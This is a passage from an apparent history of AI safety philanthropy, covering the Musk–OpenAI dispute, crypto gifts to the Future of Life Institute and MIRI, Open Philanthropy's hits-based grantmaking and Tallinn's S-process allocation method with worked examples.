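Altman said in 2019 that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, 2019). Fortune pointed out that United Way, a large network of American charities, raised $4.6 billion every year, so charity could in principle raise $10 billion. But United Way raises money for familiar causes such as education and health, and OpenAI had raised only half of its $100 million target.

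In a lawsuit first filed in 2024, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking a charity he had paid for and turning it into a business for their own benefit. In a passage of his court filing reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he accepts that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would need more money than a nonprofit could raise from donations. He maintains that he wanted any new entity to support the nonprofit's mission, and that the other founders hid their plans from him. Brockman had written in his notes that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

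OpenAI answered by publishing longer extracts from the same notes. In a September 2017 call, Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation that would still be "essentially philanthropic", and said the nonprofit should survive "in some form". OpenAI says the talks failed because he wanted a majority of the shares and full control. Both OpenAI and Musk's lawyers chose which passages to publish, so neither selection is a neutral record.

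The two sides hardly disagreed about money. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" at the figure of $10 billion. He was almost certainly right about donors in 2017, though nobody fully tested it. Musk himself might have paid a large part of the sum. But in his notes of a conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Brockman wrote that Musk would not risk his fortune or give up on Mars, where he hoped to build a city. Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything.

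Donations were too small for OpenAI's chosen project, which was to build AGI before Google by using enormous amounts of computing. A laboratory that had only studied safety, or had accepted being years behind, could have run on $50 million a year. The Future of Life Institute supported 37 teams for up to three years with about $7 million.

A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged under questioning that no contract governed his gifts. He said he had relied on OpenAI's stated mission and its charter: "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit." On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

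The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal he believed he would have won on that point. He had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal the next day. Other donors who care what legal form a young organisation later takes may need to attach written terms to a large gift.

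### A gift of cryptocurrency

The Future of Life Institute received a much larger gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The institute's reported endowment for that year was $665.8 million, more than 66 times what Musk had promised in 2015. In July it announced a new $25 million grant programme, less than 4 percent of the endowment.

The amount the institute could spend may have been quite different from the reported $665.8 million, because the gift arrived as cryptocurrency. The price can change greatly between the day a donor gives the coins and the day the charity sells them. Selling a very large holding also pushes the price down, because there may not be enough buyers at the quoted price.

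Even a fraction of the sum would have changed the institute. In 2015 its volunteers relied on one donor's $10 million and on a second funder to pay for proposals the budget could not cover. It now has more than 35 full-time staff. An organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars can spend its investment income each year without having to raise more money. At a 4 percent return, for example, $500 million would yield $20 million a year, nearly three times what the entire 2015 competition awarded.

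### Fortunes made from AI

By 2025, some of the largest potential donors to AI research had made their money from AI. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board valued the stake held by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion, almost 950 times the cash that donors had given. Their gifts had left the nonprofit with a claim on whatever the company became, though the gifts did not create all that value, since investors and customers supplied far more money.

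That figure can rise or fall with the share price even if no money is given away. AP reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, which would have made a stake of about a quarter worth some $213 billion. Most of this wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, and the foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them to turn much of it into grants.

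The foundation's actual grants have been much smaller. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes awards to 208 organisations for work such as training young people in technology and supporting veterans' mental health. The awards averaged about $195,000, close to the average of the 2015 safety grants, and totalled 0.03 percent of the foundation's holding. In March 2026 Fortune reported on a far larger promise of $1 billion, but given OpenAI's history, it is uncertain how much of that will be paid.

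Few of the 208 grants were related to speculative research. A foundation with $130 billion could pay for all the AI safety research in this history many times over, but it can also spend everything on health, education and local charities, regardless of where its money came from.

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a second source. Its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and some employees have pledged shares. Amodei helped choose the winners of the 2015 competition, and several of his colleagues had long been connected to the effective altruism movement, so AI safety groups have better reason to expect money from them than from most newly rich people.

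Until November 2026, anyone who wanted to honour such a pledge held shares with no public market. Anthropic's share offering that month gave the shares a daily price and, in time, many buyers. A donor can now give listed shares to a charity, which can sell them for cash, and under American tax law the donor generally avoids tax on the gain. Employees of newly listed companies usually must wait some months to sell.

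The offering did not turn the pledges into donations. Someone who has promised shares worth $10 million may wait for a higher price. If the price falls by 30 percent instead, the charity receives $7 million. Many donors first move shares into a donor-advised fund, where they count as given for tax purposes although no research group has received anything. A recipient that hires staff before a pledge is paid takes the same risk that OpenAI took in 2015, when its founders announced $1 billion in funding and then had to raise it.

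### Money from the companies under study

If money made from AI pays for AI safety research, many of the people who investigate and criticise AI companies may come to depend on those companies' success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics during litigation connected with its restructuring, while its foundation has given money to other nonprofits. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition formed to watch the restructuring, asked whether the foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

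A researcher hoping for a second grant may choose a less awkward subject even if the funder never threatens anybody. The foundation also has a reason to want the company to prosper. If a strict new safety law reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a stake of $130 billion would lose $13 billion, about 320 times what the foundation gave to the 208 nonprofits.

Ownership can also give a charity power over the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring proposal, found that the final agreement lets the foundation approve safety decisions and stop the release of a model. The foundation's board also appoints the company's directors. The campaigners thought OpenAI's use of these powers might matter more than their wording, and listed five signs to look for over the following year.

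Donors can loosen the connection in other ways. They can sell their shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, so that the money for grants no longer depends on one company's share price. Anthropic's listing makes this easier. They can also let independent reviewers choose the recipients, as the Future of Life Institute did with Musk's money, though the donor has usually already chosen the subject.

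Musk's gift did not stop the institute from taking positions unwelcome to AI companies. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. But Musk signed the letter and started a rival company, xAI, the same year, and the pause would have held back OpenAI before it held back him. The institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence is better evidence of independence, because the ban would bind every company, including Musk's. By then the institute had Buterin's money and did not need grants from AI companies or their employees.

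## Open Philanthropy: a foundation that set out to fund unlikely successes

Before AI companies made their founders and staff rich, much of the money for AI safety came from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna left her job as a reporter at The Wall Street Journal to work full-time on giving their fortune away. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, the organisation that advised them. He had told donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute, but five years later he and his colleagues set out to fund about half of its budget.

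### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz and Tuna were the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their money. They started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and had about $16 billion by the early 2020s, according to the encyclopedia article *Open Philanthropy*. GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, also in 2011, to look beyond proven health programmes, and it formed a partnership with Good Ventures. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

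Good Ventures supplied the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff looked for ways to spend it. In 2016 a grant needed approval from only two people, Tuna and Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy could therefore make decisions almost as easily as the small foundations Yudkowsky had hoped to find in 2002, even though it had billions of dollars.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012, Karnofsky thought the most important fact about the Singularity Institute was that so few experts endorsed it. He assumed that any important subject had a community of qualified people somewhere, and that if those people ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down.

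*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, describes how he lost this belief. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the dangers of superhuman AI, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them. The colleagues did not seem to have particular reasons for dismissing the danger.

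Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents, which he had suspected was their unspoken objection. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that there were no strong counterarguments.

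Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, had also changed his view of tools. Researchers were excited about it, and it seemed to make agents easier to build than he had thought. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the dangers of advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly given them more thought than Bostrom or some of the institute's staff.

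Karnofsky was right that the silence of people who have never studied an argument is weak evidence against it. But their silence doesn't support the argument either, so his new position rested on his own judgement and that of people he had come to trust, many of whom belonged to the effective altruism movement. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had strong ties to the movement, and he thought his social circle had influenced him a little. He also wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

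He had become less strict about evidence in general. When he co-founded GiveWell in 2007, he believed that people achieved things mainly by trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. He then read about Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, research organisations that had produced valuable inventions with little competition and few people to answer to. He still thought anyone without time to investigate would do well to give to GiveWell's recommended charities, but he was now willing to consider projects that gave no early sign of whether they were working.

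### Ten grants and nine failures

In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky turned these views into a policy he called "hits-based giving". Venture capitalists expect a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, and he suspected that the best philanthropy worked the same way. Open Philanthropy would therefore consider projects more than 90 percent likely to fail.

He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the second had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he regarded them as equally good.

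If a foundation makes ten of the risky grants, nine fail, and the tenth prevents 5,000 deaths, the foundation has done as well as if it had made ten safe grants. If the tenth prevents 20,000 deaths, it has done four times as well, even though it spent $9 million on projects that failed. It could not have avoided spending that $9 million, because it did not know in advance which project would succeed.

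Nine failures in ten is only an average. If ten unrelated projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 39 percent chance that exactly one succeeds, a 26 percent chance that two or more do, and a 35 percent chance that all ten fail.

A foundation that wants unlikely successes has to drop some habits that make sense elsewhere. Karnofsky did not want to require strong evidence, because strong evidence usually exists only after other funders have paid for it. He wanted staff to know what experts thought without having to follow their advice. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, since a compromise among many people is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary.

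Karnofsky also worried that staff would avoid good grants because they would be hard to explain in public. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff argue for a grant in an internal memo, and other employees wrote the public explanation after Tuna and Karnofsky had accepted the basic case. GiveWell had tried to persuade its readers with published evidence, but Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy's explanations would often leave readers unsure whether it had made a good decision.

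#### Katharine McCormick and the pill

Karnofsky's examples of hits included the contraceptive pill. Jonathan Eig's history, *The Birth of the Pill*, credits the philanthropist Katharine McCormick as the only funder of the crucial early research. McCormick had a biology degree and a fortune from her late husband's family, who made farm machinery. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger advised her. Karnofsky thought governments and other funders neglected the research because contraception was so controversial in the 1950s. McCormick could ignore the controversy because she needed nobody's approval to spend her own money. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

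McCormick's bet was easier to check than a bet on AI safety. Researchers could give the pill to volunteers and count the pregnancies, so she knew within a few years whether it worked. Nobody can run a similar trial on a superhuman AI that does not exist yet.

Karnofsky acknowledged that learning from famous successes risks overlooking forgotten failures. He replied that his examples came from a short list of very prominent philanthropists, so they were not a few lucky winners among thousands. This is a partial answer, because he did not count how many of the same philanthropists' other risky projects had failed.

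### How to tell bold from foolish

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can excuse every failure. Suppose it believes each grant has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, but the true chance is 1 percent.

| Ten grants of $1 million each | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths prevented | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe grants | 100 percent | 5,000 | 0 |
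| Risky grants, if the funder is right | 10 percent | 5,000 | 35 percent |
| Risky grants, if the funder is too optimistic | 1 percent | 500 | 90 percent |

The optimistic funder does only a tenth as much good as a cautious one would. Yet ten failures in a row would not reveal the mistake, because a funder with sound judgement would see the same result about one time in three. Fifty failures in a row would make the difference clear, since a sound funder has only a 0.5 percent chance of such a run, compared with 61 percent for the optimistic one. But a foundation may never see that many results if each project takes decades to succeed or fail.

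Karnofsky knew that his approach could look arrogant, and sometimes be arrogant. He wanted staff to study the best arguments against each grant, admit their doubts, and consider how much harm a misguided project could do. These are sensible precautions, but nobody outside the organisation could make it follow them. It had no customers or voters to lose, and its recipients had good reason not to complain.

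Personal relationships made this worse. Karnofsky did not want staff to recuse themselves from decisions about friends, because friends who shared their values might have the best ideas. He promised that staff would disclose such connections to the people approving a grant. Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about these connections in August 2017.

The political theorist Rob Reich has defended foundations while accepting much of this criticism. In *Just Giving* (2018), he treats a large foundation as a form of private power that voters cannot remove and that taxpayers subsidize through tax deductions. He argues that a democracy may still have reason to allow it because a foundation does not face elections or shareholders and can therefore pay for experiments that take decades. A government can then adopt the ones that work after a public debate.

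AI safety partly fits this defence, because private donors paid for the research for years before the National Science Foundation and the British government joined in. But Reich's argument works only if other people can eventually see how an experiment turned out, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone who could judge the Singularity Institute's work.

### Twelve reviewers and half a million dollars

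The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, and by 2016 it was doing mathematical research full-time. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in. Open Philanthropy considered giving it about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy's account of its decision describes an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, with a preference for work by newer staff. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

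Most of the research concerned "logical uncertainty", or how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove. MIRI hoped that such theory would help people design AI systems that behave reliably.

The reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though they made an exception for one and disagreed widely about another. The staff compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's chosen problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, so this objection looks stronger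 now.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they spent much longer discussing it. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality, but a donor also had no practical way to judge it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, nevertheless welcomed the reviews as a valuable record.

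Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, about a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend that year. The staff thought their own assessment might be wrong, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. The staff credited MIRI with having explained since 2001 why an AI's goals might not match people's, when hardly anyone else was writing about it. They also wanted the field to include people who expected standard methods to fail.

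Their complaints about MIRI went beyond its papers. MIRI had done more than any other organisation to publicise the danger, but they believed its undiplomatic way of talking had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it, and so less willing to work on it.

The staff saw a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount that would best signal their mixed opinion, because other donors would notice the grant. MIRI (2016) reported that it was the largest grant it had received so far and the second-largest single contribution of any kind.

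### Larger grants, fewer explanations

Open Philanthropy had said it would probably need a stronger case to keep supporting MIRI beyond two or three years, but it increased its support after one year. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

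The review worked much like a golden ticket, but it was only one reason for the increase. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

Open Philanthropy granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute another $2.65 million over two years in 2019. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) attributes the size of that grant to the combined judgements of a committee, which also set the next one, $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Karnofsky had argued for as few decision-makers as possible, but a group was now setting the amounts for his best-known long shot. A committee can still make bold grants if its members all belong to a circle that takes the idea seriously.

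Including money left from the 2019 grant, MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or about 60 percent of its budget. That was nearly nine times the yearly rate of 2016, although Open Philanthropy said its view of the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI was much the same. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to contribute $1.46 million of this funding. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and replaced his share in full from other sources.

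| Year | Donor | Amount given to MIRI | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | Three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million | Two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million | Two years |
| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | Up to $2.5 million a year until 2024, and the rest in 2025 |
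| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | None announced |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | Only if other donors gave as much |

Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI totaled $14.6 million, and the 2020 grant seems to have been the last. MIRI says technical research was its main focus until about 2022. It then turned to warning the public and governments, because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time.

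The grants have not produced a hit in MIRI's mathematics so far. Open Philanthropy had also hoped for benefits that nobody could predict, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is debatable whether the book counts as a return on grants made mostly for research. Open Philanthropy expected most grants under its policy to fail, so one disappointing recipient could not discredit the policy.

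### Cryptocurrency and the appeal of 2025

In May 2021, MIRI announced two gifts that together were worth more than everything Open Philanthropy had given it. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the larger one, 3,001 tokens of the cryptocurrency MKR from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The other was a surprise gift from Vitalik Buterin of 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $4.4 million.

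The anonymous donor left MIRI free to choose its projects but limited how fast it could spend the money. The limit of $2.5 million a year guaranteed MIRI funding through 2024, covering between a third and a half of its annual costs. It also prevented MIRI from hiring a large staff at once and running out of money two years later. Selling the tokens protected MIRI from a fall in their price before it needed the cash.

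After six years without a fundraiser, MIRI needed money for its new work on publicity and policy, and did not know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematics would fund this too. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million after spending about $7.1 million that year, and planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). It wanted two years of costs in reserve, or $16 million, so it asked for $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million that other donors gave.

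Donors gave just over $1.8 million and MIRI received the full $1.6 million match, for a total of about $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. The $1.8 million cannot include the match, because MIRI had to raise at least $1.6 million from others to receive all of it. If the forecast of its reserves was right, MIRI started 2026 with enough money for about 20 months.

MIRI got the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had wanted in 2012 for a research team, and it formed the team. But for 2026 it planned to spend more on outreach than on research, with $3.2 million for outreach and about $2.3 million for research. Much of the research money was for studying treaties and ways to monitor AI chips.

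### One funder for most of a field

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI little compared with what it later spent on AI safety. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving, lists totals for technical safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 24 times what it had given MIRI in four grants.

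The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, compares the main grantmakers. Its figures for Coefficient Giving cover a slightly wider range of work.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
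| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72 percent | 54 percent |

The shares are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute, and the table leaves out government programmes and the AI companies' own safety teams. The apparent fall in 2026 depends on forecasts. As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without its $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 percent. Moskovitz separately contributed to a joint grant round with Jaan Tallinn.

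When one funder provides more than half of a field's money, a group it rejects may be unable to find funding elsewhere. Other donors may take the rejection as a sign the group is weak, and new researchers may choose subjects they expect the funder to like. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cover at most 20 percent of GiveWell's operating costs. They had no such limit for MIRI, which relied on Open Philanthropy for about 60 percent of its budget in 2020.

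In 2024, recipients saw the danger of relying on one funder when Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. It also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. The staff acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. Good Ventures changed its mind about this research in 2025.

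Moskovitz explained at the time that each unusual cause took attention as well as money, and that he had to be willing to defend it to other people. Even a donor with no committee can worry about looking foolish, and if that donor funds most of a field, one person's discomfort can leave a subject unfunded.

#### What the money did to the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into a single community with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. In their view, the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other, and its members carry its assumptions into companies, universities and government.

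Both sides agree that the money had a large effect. Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The two sides disagree about whether the people it supported were right about which dangers mattered. A study of the community's habits cannot settle that question or show what researchers would have worked on if somebody else had funded them.

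Karnofsky had answered a similar criticism in 2016. He accepted that his staff might end up in a bubble of people who agreed with them, but thought that avoiding ideas from that circle would mean missing some of the best grants. Open Philanthropy's record gives him some support, although its staff still decided which dissenting views were worth funding. The foundation funded MIRI while doubting its research, and it helped fund university scientists with no connection to effective altruism through the Future of Life Institute's competition.

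#### A new name and other people's money

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. A coefficient is a multiplier, and the organisation wanted to multiply the effect of gifts from other donors as well as from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had by then given more than $4 billion with its help. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join and offered advice to anyone planning to give more than $250,000 a year.

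In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was about a fifth of its total giving. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money received before Open Philanthropy changed its name had gone to global health, so AI safety still depended heavily on the couple behind Good Ventures.

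In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It offers them $200,000 to $2 million to begin with, then up to $20 million, and eventually $200 million or more. In 2010, Goertzel had asked for $25 million over five years and found no funder, though that money was for building AGI rather than reducing its risks.

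Coefficient Giving supports some AI safety companies in exchange for shares. If it kept the shares, it could profit from the AI policies that its other grants promote. In October 2026 it said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving thinks it may invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth when the charity sells them.

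## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who has supported AI safety for longer than Moskovitz and Tuna, asks a changing group of outside evaluators how they would allocate his money, and a computer program combines their answers. Moskovitz and Tuna pay a permanent staff to find grants for them to make, but in 2026 Moskovitz put some of his money through Tallinn's system.

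### From reader to donor

Tallinn studied physics in Estonia and became a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service that eBay bought in 2005. He later came across Yudkowsky's writing about superhuman AI. The argument alarmed him, so he looked for someone who could refute it. Nobody did so to his satisfaction, and he began to support the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had expected to find rich supporters in roughly this way.

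At the end of 2010, Jaan Tallinn was one of two donors who matched other people's gifts up to $125,000. Anissimov (2010) quotes his reasons in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. Tallinn thought people had become the dominant species through intelligence and would lose that position to machines this century, and that there was "only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously, so he was willing to follow one ten time zones away.

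Tallinn also discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors to hold back, but Tallinn kept giving. They had heard many of the same arguments, but Tallinn didn't have to justify his decision to anyone else, as Karnofsky did to GiveWell's readers.

Tallinn then helped to start two organisations with closer ties to universities. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and told him that, in pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn initially gave about $200,000, roughly an eighth of what Thiel's foundation gave the Singularity Institute in total. His money helped to give the subject a place at a famous university, which the Singularity Institute had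 never had.

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it attracted $10 million from Musk within a year. The size of Tallinn's own founding gift is less well documented.

### A fund with little money of its own

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, co-founded that charity and set up the fund with Tallinn's support. The fund describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations, while donors make most of the grants. It also has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

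In 2020, Tallinn made a separate promise to give away a minimum amount each year for five years. The minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that the lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, which set the minimum at $42 million. His grants came to $51 million, and he spent another $2 million on administration and software. Because he used the year's lowest price, a brief boom could not commit him to more than he could afford. Recipients bore the risk of a crash, since a fall to $1,000 would have reduced the minimum to $20 million.

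### How the S-process works

The fund divides money using the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). Critch, Tallinn, the programmer Oliver Habryka and two others developed it, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

1. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a quick award from a standing group of 30 to 40 people.
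2. The donors agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, who study the applications.
3. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve that shows how much good every further dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. The curve can never rise.
4. The recommenders read one another's notes, meet several times and revise their curves. The software shows them where they disagree most.
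5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much good he expects from each further dollar that a particular recommender controls.
6. The program hands out the money in small steps, typically $1,000. At each step it finds the recommender whose next dollar the donor values most, and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. It then moves along both curves and repeats the calculation.
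7. The donor looks at the results and may change them.

Recommenders gain nothing by multiplying all their scores by ten, because the program compares scores only within one person's list. The donor's curves determine how much money each recommender controls.

#### An example with $300,000

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, consider three applicants, and the donor trusts them equally. To keep the example short, the program hands out $50,000 at a time, and Ana and Ben take turns.

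| Applicant | Ana's value for the first, second and third $50,000 | Ben's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 8, 6.5, 5 |
| Policy group | 9, 7, 5 | 7, 6, 5 | 8, 6.5, 5 |
| Lone theorist | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 2 | 4.5, 4, 1 |

Ana gives her first $50,000 to the laboratory, where she values it at 10. Ben gives his to the theorist, where he values it at 9. Ana then pays the policy group, and Ben pays the theorist again because he values a second $50,000 there at 8. Ana gives her last payment to the laboratory. Ben sees little use in a third payment to the theorist, so he gives his last one to the policy group. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

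If the program had used the average scores instead, the laboratory and the policy group would have received $150,000 each. The theorist would have received nothing, because the first payment to the theorist had an average value of 4.5, lower than the 5 for the third payment to either of the others. Ben, however, thought funding the theorist was the best use of the first $50,000.

The donor could reduce Ben's influence without removing it. If Ana controlled $250,000 and Ben $50,000, the theorist would still get Ben's $50,000. To keep the theorist from getting any money, the donor would have to give Ben nothing to allocate or cancel the grant at the end.

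Averaging also led to the rejection of the bold proposal in the earlier peer review example. The S-process resembles a golden ticket, except that each recommender divides a budget instead of saving one proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) makes clear that the system deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

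#### What a zero can mean

Ana may have given the theorist zeros because she thought the work was useless or because she thought it was dangerous, and the program treats both the same. This is a serious weakness in a field where people disagree about which research could cause a catastrophe. Some of the Singularity Institute's sympathisers were glad when Goertzel could not raise money, but under the S-process a single admirer with a budget could have funded him.

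Ana can still try to persuade Ben in a meeting, or ask the donor to step in. In the first round of 2021, she could also have kept the grant off the public list, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), but the donor could still have paid it. Recommenders in the next round agreed to give up this veto because they worried that not using it would seem like endorsing the grant.

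The method also tempts people to hide what they think. If Ana and Ben both like the laboratory, whoever pays for it has less left for their other favourites. Ben might give it a low score and hope Ana pays. One recommender from 2021 saw many opportunities for this kind of strategy, but thought the group had mostly been honest.

### The average as one more adviser

Tallinn has since given the average opinion a small role. In 2025 the program created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were an average of everyone else's. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year, or about 10 percent.

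Six of the twelve human recommenders worked in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. These groups often recommended very different amounts for the same applicant.

| Applicant in 2025 | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS, which supports AI safety researchers from other fields | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | 0 | 0 |
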